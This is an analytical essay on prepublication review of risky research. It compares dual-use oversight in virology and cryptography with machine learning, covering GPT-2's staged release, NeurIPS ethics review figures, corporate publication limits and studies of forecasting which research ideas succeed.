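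Many journals did not review papers for danger at all. Researchers at a US environmental health institute wrote to 400 life science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, only 12 of those journals (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Policies and reviews may well have been even rarer among the 245 journals that did not reply.

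Editors, journal committees or outside boards ended up in favour of publication in every famous case listed in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*: the reconstructed 1918 virus, the H5N1 papers, similar work on another bird flu called H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Editors often asked authors to say more about their safety precautions, so review did change some papers, mostly by adding to them.

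### One result that stayed out of print

In 2013, the discoverers of a new type of botulinum toxin, which causes a paralysing illness, published their paper without the toxin's genetic sequence and kept the sequence out of public databases. They believed that no effective treatment existed and planned to withhold the sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. They consulted several federal agencies, and the journal agreed to the omission.

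Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence is now public. So the authors had been too pessimistic about treatment, but their caution caused only a limited delay.

This went far more smoothly than the H5N1 case. The authors wanted to withhold the sequence, so nobody had to force them. The paper was still worth reading without it, and they had a clear reason to release it later. A machine learning paper about a specific security flaw might meet those conditions, because the authors can publish the rest once a developer fixes the flaw. It is much harder to see what would make it safe to release a better way to train models in general, as an antitoxin would for the sequence.

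### Why reviewers flag so little

Perhaps reviewers flag few papers because few are dangerous. Most biology papers do not help anyone make a weapon, and there have been few real attacks to show scientists what an attacker would want. But the US government spent heavily after 2001 on the kind of research that the Fink report had worried about, so a handful of flags seems low. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* also reports that 89 of 209 respondents at public institutions, or 43 percent, said that their workplace did research covered by the government's DURC policy. These answers suggest that some papers are dangerous, though the share could still be tiny, since a large university would count with only one such project.

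Rappert finds several reasons to suspect that reviewers miss risks. Many biologists know little about how others could misuse their work, yet most systems rely on them to flag dangerous work. Reviewers may understand the experiment but not the people who might exploit it. To estimate the risk, they would have to guess who might use a result, for what, how soon, and what defences would exist by then. Nobody has given them a reliable way to do this.

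Reviewers also look at one paper at a time. Science builds up gradually, so an author can nearly always point out that earlier work suggested the same thing. The mousepox scientists argued that research from before and after their paper also showed how to make viruses deadlier, though it attracted much less attention. A reviewer could approve ten papers that each add a little without noticing the one that makes the combined results dangerous.

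The burden of proof helps explain why journals publish papers they have flagged as potentially dangerous, which a failure to notice danger cannot explain. Rappert observes that reviewers tend to assume that research has benefits but ask for evidence of its risks. When both are hard to measure, this approach nearly always favours publication. A reviewer who assumed the risks and asked for evidence of the benefits could reject the same paper.

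Authors may also hold back before any reviewer is involved. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. The changes affected what they did, whom they worked with, or what they communicated. Only 16 percent of those contacted finished the survey, and scientists who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. But if even a few percent of authors hold back, their decisions would outnumber the formal flags.

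The most likely explanation is that journals are poor at detecting dangerous papers and strongly prefer to publish, and that some authors show restraint that nobody records. The flag counts alone are not enough to confirm this, because journals have published so little about what they reviewed and why. Independent experts, including some who know about security, could learn more by rereading a random sample of published papers and counting how many the journals should have stopped to consider.

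### From papers to projects

David Relman, one of the NSABB's dissenters, said of the last-minute review of the flu papers, "This is not the way any of us wants to see these issues discussed." By the time a manuscript exists, the researchers have spent years on the work, colleagues have heard about it, and the journal wants to print it. A funder can ask for changes before any of this has happened, and it can refuse to pay for the work without censoring anyone.

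On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government told its agencies to identify and monitor DURC projects they funded. Keim objected that the new rules did not require review by anyone without a stake in the work. The government later added policies on H5N1 projects in 2013, universities' own reviews in 2014 and viruses that might cause a pandemic in 2017.

Early review would probably have caught the H5N1 projects, because their purpose was itself worrying. It might well have missed the mousepox experiment, because a reviewer would have seen a proposal for pest control. The NSA had the same difficulty with Rivest's grant application. Project review therefore works best when researchers say in advance that they are trying to do something dangerous, and it still needs a way to handle unexpected results.

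In 2024 the government combined its rules into one policy with two categories of research. The NIH expected researchers to assess their own projects and expected institutions to have a review body. Work in the riskier category also needed approval from a committee at the health department, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not learn the details of risky projects.

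The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a microbe or toxin more harmful. The NIH ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with poor oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a notice from the University of Maine. Some researchers welcomed tighter rules but thought the order was so vague that it could stop fairly safe work too, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for a new policy had passed without one.

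The suspension reached well beyond pandemic viruses. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 40 projects were paused and that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### US policy in 2026

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released on 20 July. It lists seven outcomes, and the government will not fund research that is likely to achieve any of them if it could also do serious damage to society. Six of the Fink report's seven classes, which in 2003 were reasons to look more closely at an experiment, reappear in some form and can now be reasons not to fund it. The list also includes bringing back an extinct microbe, so the government could no longer fund a project like the 1918 flu reconstruction. The H5N1 studies would probably be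 ineligible too.

Most of the checking happens before any money changes hands:

1. Researchers decide whether their project could produce one of the seven outcomes, and state their answer in writing.
2. If it could, a committee at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the project away from the forbidden outcomes.
3. An independent federal body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
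4. If the project goes ahead, the researchers must stop when they get an unexpectedly dangerous result, and report it within 24 hours.

Each year, the federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said there was nothing to review. People who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. These are big improvements on a system that relied on authors to come forward. The policy gives much less attention to publication, suggesting only that journals "could consider" stricter review for risky papers.

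It also depends heavily on federal money. Institutions that take none are only encouraged to follow the rules, and extending the ban to all privately funded research would take a new law. A similar scheme for AI would have a large gap, because the leading AI companies pay for their own research. The ban also excludes purely computational biology unless a foreign organisation or country of concern is involved, although the White House plans to have a group follow developments where AI and biology meet.

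In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The ASM said shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". His uncertainty is reasonable, because the policy's reach depends so much on how officials interpret phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences".

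Those interpretations were slow to come. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which means mid-November, and another gives them 180 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspended projects must wait until NIH has set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries as late as 16 November, still told researchers to watch for the guidance. It also still described the projects as paused, a year and a half after the order that stopped them.

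## How machine learning publishes, and the restrictions it has tried

A machine learning paper is often public before any reviewer has read it. Authors post a draft, or preprint, on arXiv, a free website that hosts papers in computer science and several other fields. They also send the paper to a conference, whose reviewers take months to decide. NeurIPS (2026) allows preprints in its handbook so that authors can publicly date their work and share it quickly. It also encourages authors to submit their code, and expects public links to the code once a paper is accepted. Authors can also choose to make a rejected paper public, marked as rejected, on the website where NeurIPS runs its reviews.

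Many AI companies prefer to announce their models in blog posts and technical reports, according to Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghosh, quoted in the Chinese news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), says peer review can take months or years and start-ups move faster than that. Nobody outside the company has to see such a report before the company publishes it.

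Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 3,240 in 2017, the year the Transformer paper appeared, to 15,671 in 2024, according to Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track that year, of which the conference accepted 5,290. That is more than 200 times the yearly output of the cryptographers the NSA dealt with, and NeurIPS is only one of several large conferences.

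A quick look at every paper would still be feasible. At an hour each, about eleven people could get through the 2025 submissions in a year. Getting the papers before everyone else does would be much harder.

### Who could stop a paper

Preprint servers could screen papers before posting them, and arXiv already turns some away. According to *AI, libraries, and literacy*, the server stopped accepting review articles in computer science (papers that survey other people's work) in early 2026, after AI tools had contributed to a flood of poor manuscripts. But servers, like conferences, can't stop authors from posting a rejected paper on their own website.

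Conferences can also screen for things other than scientific merit. For its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write most of the text themselves, and the organisers checked whether they had. Conferences have leverage over researchers because jobs and promotions depend partly on accepted papers, but they make their decisions too late to keep anything secret.

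Employers see their researchers' results first, and they can discipline or dismiss someone who publishes without permission. Universities do this much less often, although *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind had all started ethics reviews that help decide whether projects go ahead. As in virology, a review at that stage happens before there is a paper to leak.

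### GPT-2

The field's best-known experiment with withholding research involved GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article, which was impressive at the time. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that OpenAI feared people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse.

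OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, and it used a staged release, starting with the smallest:

- **February 2019:** a paper, some code for generating text, and a model with 117 million parameters (124 million by OpenAI's later count). OpenAI kept back the larger models, the training code and key parts of the dataset.
- **May:** a model with 345 million parameters. OpenAI also offered the two largest models to selected partners who were working on defences.
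- **August:** a model with 774 million parameters.
- **November:** the full model, with 1.5 billion.

OpenAI expected its bigger models to be more useful to criminals because they wrote more reliably. In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, its researchers said that staggering the releases would "allow time for risk analyses" and let them use what they learned from the small models to decide about the large ones. OpenAI said in its six-month update that misuse of the August model, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan to release the last model.

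In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of their own model with 1.5 billion parameters before OpenAI released its own. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. They first had to build their own version of the dataset, which OpenAI had not released. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading their version nearly 500,000 times a month.

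OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged release. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, made a copy and planned to publish it, then decided against it to support the new norm. Although some developers held back, one team was enough to make the largest size available about three months before OpenAI released it.

When OpenAI released the last GPT-2 model, it said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), but had seen no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't know about every threat, and that motivated people could replicate a language model without its help.

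An absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because a comparable model had been public since August. But few criminals may have heard of the students' version, and three months is a short time to look for harm.

The delay could have done even less to limit acceleration. OpenAI published its paper on the first day, so any well-funded laboratory could read how the company had built GPT-2 and see that larger models of this kind performed better. Releasing the material it withheld would have saved other people work. A reviewer trying to slow the field would have had to stop the paper, and perhaps the unicorn story too, since a striking result shows competitors what is worth trying.

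Some people accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". Oren Etzioni, whose institute used a staged release for a similar model called Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wanted to create an example for the future. He argued that the field would need experience of handling high-stakes research but had none, so OpenAI was starting to build it.

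OpenAI's example had some influence. Crootof describes how Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and how AI21 Labs published only a model about as large as those already available. These were small sacrifices, made when language models earned very little money. OpenAI also judged its own work. It consulted partners, but nobody outside the company could have required it to wait longer or to publish sooner.

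### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences gave the field its first regular review by outsiders. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and if its technical reviews were strong enough, it went to a group of ethics advisers. The advisers looked at 13 papers, and the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes.

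The next year NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if it had little chance of acceptance. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. The organisers put conditions on eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

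Other years and conferences produced similar results:

| Conference | Papers submitted | Flagged or sent to ethics review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted with conditions |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted after changes |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 (8%) | 1 rejected and 6 accepted after changes, across the conference |
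| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported |

NAACL is a conference on language processing. NAACL (2021) reports how many papers went to its ethics committee, and NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports what happened to them. The 2023 figures come from NeurIPS (2023).

These reviewers flag a far larger share of papers than the virology journals did, mainly because they look for many more kinds of problem. In 2021 these included privacy, bias, copyright, plagiarism and the treatment of people who label data. Some concerns involved misuse, such as software that generates fake faces or voices, and papers that revealed a security flaw before the affected system's owner knew about it. For most NAACL papers accepted with conditions, the organisers wanted to know how the authors had collected data or treated human subjects. Almost none of these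 cases tested whether a reviewer could spot a dangerous advance in capability.

Reviewers mostly did not agree on which papers to flag for ethical concerns. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had only about a 13 percent chance of being flagged by the other. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, about a quarter of the time one saw an ethical issue and the other did not.

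Many flags were mistakes. Some reviewers used them for papers they disliked, and in 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem. In both years the organisers also searched for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and found papers that reviewers should have flagged. Better instructions would help with some of these errors. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for a reviewing system shared by language conferences, require anyone who flags a paper to explain why.

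The NeurIPS procedure in 2026 is still gentle:

1. Authors fill in a checklist about ethics, effects on society and whether others could reproduce the work. Answering "no" to a question is not usually a reason for rejection.
2. A technical reviewer, or the area chair who supervises the reviewers, flags a paper that may break the conference's code of ethics.
3. Ethics reviewers, who volunteer to read up to five papers each, comment on the risks and suggest changes. The authors can reply.
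4. The people who judge the paper's scientific merit take these comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject anything, but the program chairs, who run the whole process, can do so in extreme cases.

NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that such rejections are rare, and that authors have received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. By then the preprint may have been online for months. The procedure can improve a paper or keep it out of the conference, but it was never meant to keep a result secret.

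Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it wants safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. The code does not list speeding up AI progress in general as a concern. NeurIPS also asks authors to disclose enough for others to reproduce their results, and for a new training method, a reviewer worried about acceleration would want to prevent that disclosure. If the existing ethics review also had to screen for acceleration, its volunteers would have to enforce two conflicting rules.

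### What researchers said in 2019

Researchers once seemed fairly open to more review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. They asked whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". Of the 524 respondents, 20 percent strongly agreed and 39 percent somewhat agreed. People who knew more about AI safety, and people who wanted the field to give safety higher priority, were more likely to agree.

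The 59 percent figure, which supporters of review often want to use, came from a question about a mild form of review. The question defined review as a strong norm or policy of having "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. A researcher could agree to such a discussion and still expect to publish every time. The question did not mention letting outsiders delay a paper or slowing AI progress.

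Answers to another question suggest that many supporters of review would have objected to withholding methods. Zhang and colleagues asked how openly researchers should share each part of their work, and 84 percent of those asked about the high-level description of the methods said authors must share it every time. Only 22 percent said the same about the trained model. If the answers to both questions represent the same population, at least 43 percent of researchers both supported review and thought that authors must always describe their methods. They would probably have accepted something like the GPT-2 release, which held back a model for a while, but review of capability research would have to hold back the methods.

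The survey is also dated. It ran in September and October 2019, between the third and fourth stages of the GPT-2 release and three years before ChatGPT. NeurIPS now receives more than three times as many papers, which means many of today's authors had not started publishing then. Some will be more worried about AI than researchers were in 2019, and others have a financial stake in it through stock options. Only 17 percent of the people contacted took part, and they were less cited and more likely to work at universities than those who did not.

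### Companies stop publishing

Commercial pressure caused the biggest change since 2019. Technology companies used to attract academics by promising that they could continue to publish. After ChatGPT showed how much money language models could make, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers, as Semafor reported in February 2024.

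Google DeepMind had been one of the more open AI laboratories. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead over competitors. The reported changes included a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI.

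Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called this the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily as before. Her company benefits from other people's published research, but so do most universities and small firms in the field.

Many newer companies have never regularly published research. John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies that reached a valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. 许 reports that more than half had never led a paper or preprint, meaning none of their researchers was its first or corresponding author. Even at OpenAI, whose papers received nearly 40 percent of the citations in the study, only eight of about 4,500 employees had led five or more. In 2025 these companies produced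 about one in every thousand AI papers.

That study did not count blog posts or technical reports, so it overstates how secretive the companies are. But the reports have also become less informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of a new study, says that the industry is withholding key information.

The reasons are mostly commercial. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told 许 that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the Transformer as a warning. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for the patents, and its rivals built their businesses on the idea.

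Some Chinese laboratories still publish their methods. DeepSeek, for example, released the weights of its V4 models along with a report describing its version of Muon. A company trying to catch up can gain reputation, users and recruits this way, and it has less of a lead to protect. It might become more secretive if it took the lead.

### Does company vetting count as review?

A company that requires its scientists to get permission before publishing is doing a kind of prepublication review. Several leading companies have apparently done this for years and still been able to hire researchers. This is decent evidence that papers can reach a reviewer before publication and that the reviewer can have real authority, at least over well-paid researchers who agreed to the arrangement when they took the job.

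It is much weaker evidence that anyone can recognise danger, because the companies are mainly trying to recognise value. The two overlap when the danger is acceleration, since a method that would help a competitor train better models would usually speed up the whole field. Companies may therefore already be withholding many of the papers that a reviewer concerned about acceleration would want withheld. But they still use those methods themselves, so the leading laboratories do not slow down, and outsiders know less about how close those laboratories are to a dangerous system. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许 that AI research could speed up the development of harmful models whether companies published it or kept it secret.

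Commercial vetting is less effective at preventing misuse, since a paper that would help fraudsters may not threaten any of the company's products. Managers have more reason to object to a paper that embarrasses a product, even if it would help others defend themselves, and DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper about security. To make it harder for companies to use safety as a pretext, Crootof suggests that researchers who withhold part of their work should still explain what their system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reason is believable.

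A better test would be whether a company ever withholds a result that it would profit from publishing. GPT-2 is the nearest case, and even then critics thought OpenAI gained from the publicity. So company vetting shows that review is administratively feasible, but it would become a safety measure only if reviewers looked for different things and an outsider had the power to check their decisions.

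### Three fields compared

Machine learning lacks most of the conditions that Wallerstein thought had made review possible in cryptography. It also lacks the main protection in virology, where a reader still needs a laboratory and practical skill to make a virus from a paper's description. Someone who reads about a better optimizer can download the code and try it the same afternoon.

The largest models are a partial exception, because only a few companies can afford to train them. A scheme that covered only those companies' research would involve a handful of employers, who already read their scientists' papers before publication. It would miss all research from universities, small firms and public contests like the one that produced Muon.

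| | Cryptography around 1980 | Virology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A few dozen | About 40 flu researchers joined the H5N1 pause; the whole field is much larger | Probably tens of thousands |
| Papers a year | Fewer than 100 | Probably thousands; one publisher received 74,000 biology papers of all kinds in 2005–2008 | 21,575 submissions to one conference in 2025 |
| Expert agency | The NSA, often years ahead of public research | The NIH and federal advisers, with no secret lead over the authors | None with a clear lead; much of the expertise is inside companies |
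| Chokepoint before publication | Some federal grants; otherwise authors chose whether to submit | Funding and approval by the researchers' institution, before the experiment | The employer, for company staff; almost nothing for everyone else |
| Physical barriers to use | Low, because a microprocessor could run a new code | High, because the work needs a laboratory, virus samples and skilled staff | Low for many methods, high for training the largest models |

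## Whether reviewers can recognise a risky idea in advance

Even if every machine learning paper reached a reviewer before publication, the reviewer would have to judge whether the idea works, whether it will still matter when a company uses it to train a very large model, and whether it will lead to harm. A reviewer who misjudged any of these could hold back a harmless paper or let a dangerous one through.

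Risky ideas are harder to recognise in a proposal than in a finished paper. A finished paper reports experiments, so the reviewer can usually see that the idea worked at the scale tested. Reviewers who see proposals have a better chance of keeping a result secret, as the bird flu papers showed, but they have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

### Why a checklist suits pathogens better

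People who screen biology papers can start by searching for listed terms. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched for microbes, laboratory techniques and other terms from US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. They then looked for specific kinds of work, such as making a microbe spread more easily or escape the immune system. The Fink report's seven classes of experiment are defined in a similar way. Virologists will usually agree about whether a paper describes such a change, even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

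General machine learning methods are much harder to pick out this way. An optimizer that halves the cost of training a system to read X-rays might do the same for one that writes fraudulent emails, and the paper describing it might not mention either use.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, suggested that reviewers could ask how many people the harm could affect and how soon, how hard the knowledge is to get and how much skill it takes, and whether anyone would see the misuse coming. These questions are sensible for a program that fakes voices, but for a general method the answers depend on what other people later build with it. A reviewer could ask more bluntly whether a method makes training cheaper, but many authors hope that theirs does, so the question would pick out a large part of the field.

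Even the word "harmful" is hard to define. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology about a one-sentence definition of dual use. Of the 48 who completed it, 56 percent agreed with the definition, but most found it too vague. They also rated how vulnerable the areas they worked in were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Applications averaged 4.3 and machine learning methods for language averaged 3.2. This gap may not mean much, because an area needed only three answers to appear in the results, but it makes sense that people find it easier to imagine someone misusing a product than a method.

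Reviewers could instead list dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or imitating a person's voice, and flag any paper whose method improves one of them. This would probably work fairly well against misuse. But it would miss most of the methods that matter for acceleration, because these methods make models better at nearly everything, and the papers describing them may not mention any dangerous ability.

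### Predicting whether an idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can tell good ideas from bad ones before seeing the results. The experts read descriptions of two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and judged which had scored better in tests. The pairs came from conference papers. The 25 experts were split evenly across five topics, and about two thirds had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each, and the majority vote counted as the group's answer.

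The groups chose the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is about the rate expected by chance. Wen and colleagues also identified the best expert on each topic in retrospect, and even those five together scored only 60 percent. Ideas with complicated mathematics often misled people.

With only 45 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 36 and 64 percent, so the experts may be better than their score suggests. A real panel would also spend more than nine minutes. The result is still a bad sign for anyone who hopes a committee could pick out breakthroughs from many proposals.

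AI systems can learn to do better. Wen and colleagues trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It judged 64.4 percent of the experts' pairs correctly, and 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, leading models at the time did no better than guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) that a much smaller model can learn the same skill. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of methods, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them, and tested it on 869. It also scored about 77 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no special training.

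The main test by Mule and colleagues was easier than real forecasting in one way, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by including at least one idea in each test pair that was newer than anything GPT-4.1 had learned from. Their system also scored 63.6 percent on unpublished projects. So models do seem able to compare two methods for the same task, but a method can win such a comparison by a tiny margin. A review board would want to know whether a single idea is far better than anything before it, and a model would have few past examples from which to learn to recognise that.

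Judgements of an idea can also change once somebody carries it out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier research in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

In Kanke's own study, six AI models read recent papers and proposed 415 cheap follow-up experiments. They forecast whether each experiment would reach a target they had set, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to run. A separate AI system then attempted every one. The forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate for every experiment, but a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. There was also no good evidence that the experiment a model ranked highest was a better choice than the one it had written down first.

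Results are better when the judge can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight research problems. Each participant proposed experiments, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported back, using up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of this advantage is uncertain, and the model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback, which makes them easier than much real research. Even so, a review body with some chips and a good AI model could test a doubtful idea instead of voting on it.

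### Predicting whether it will matter

Many ideas work but make no difference to anybody. Researchers have tried several rough ways of measuring whether an idea matters, including counting a paper's citations. *TastyBench*, an early research update, asked AI models which of two papers would gain citations faster, and the models were quite bad at it. The update also suggested that citations might be a flawed measure.

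Another measure is whether other researchers soon publish something similar. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the recent papers on a topic, such as medical imaging, and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. They did this for 52 topics at 12 dates, making 624 rounds, and compared the ideas with papers from the next few months. At least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper in 48.7 percent of rounds when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 75.6 percent when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of the field. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 94.9 percent with a summary.

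Those scores look better than they are because an average round had about 313 later papers that a forecast could match. Li and colleagues also found that the Qwen models wrote broader forecasts, which can match more papers. A forecast that people will keep trying to make training more efficient is nearly certain to come true, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which paper to stop.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found that topics were easier to predict than methods. AI agents read the research in each area up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all, which the study compared with what people in that area published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, and they struggled most to turn a sensible direction into a specific approach that would work. Reviewers could use such forecasts to decide which topics to watch, but they would still have to read the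 papers.

None of these measures covers what happens when a company applies a hundred times more computing power to an idea. The experiments in *TasteVal* do not cover this either, because each ran on a single chip for at most 40 hours.

### How often reviewers agree

If experts could recognise important papers, they should choose the same ones. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees, which flagged almost entirely different papers for ethics concerns. The reviewers agreed more on scientific merit. Wen and colleagues cite 75.8 percent agreement that year on which papers to accept.

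The 75.8 percent agreement between the two NeurIPS committees is high partly because NeurIPS rejects most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would still agree about 63 percent of the time. At that acceptance rate, 75.8 percent agreement means that each committee would reject about half of the papers the other accepted, but accept only about one in six of the papers the other rejected. The committees therefore agree much less about which papers are good than about which are weak, and a reviewer looking for the next Transformer needs to be right about the best ones.

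Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a process closer to panel review. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the people in the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49 percent overall, but 68 percent when the researcher felt strongly confident, which was the case for fewer than one in five judgements. Discussion doesn't seem to have increased agreement overall, though it may have helped researchers recognise when they had good reason to be confident.

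To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

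One commenter on an online version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The complaint is fair, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. The test also measures only opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals, and the researchers could all have preferred the worse one.

### Looking back at ideas that mattered

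Some reviewers had no real chance. The grant application behind RSA, which the NSA approved, contained no method for an expert to recognise.

The Transformer's reviewers could read a finished paper, and one of them correctly expected it to change language research almost immediately. But the experiments were mostly about translation. If a reviewer had guessed that the same design would one day be used to write software and solve hard mathematics problems, they would have had to persuade Google to hold back a translation system based on that guess.

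A reviewer in 2017 who compared the Transformer with the older design at several model sizes might have seen its advantage grow, though not how far it would grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this growing advantage from models with at most 29 million parameters, small enough for many laboratories to train in 2017. But they already knew which inventions to test, while a reviewer would have had to run the same comparison for every paper that promised faster training.

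Small tests can also give conflicting results, as they did for Muon. A reviewer who saw only the tests in which AdamW did better would have judged Muon unimportant and cleared it for publication, yet DeepSeek later used it to train most of its V4 models.

Other important ideas would have been easier to spot. The second-largest item Gundlach and colleagues identified was a better way to divide computing power between bigger models and more data. Anyone worried about acceleration would have known to look closely at this, because it is advice on how to use a large training budget.

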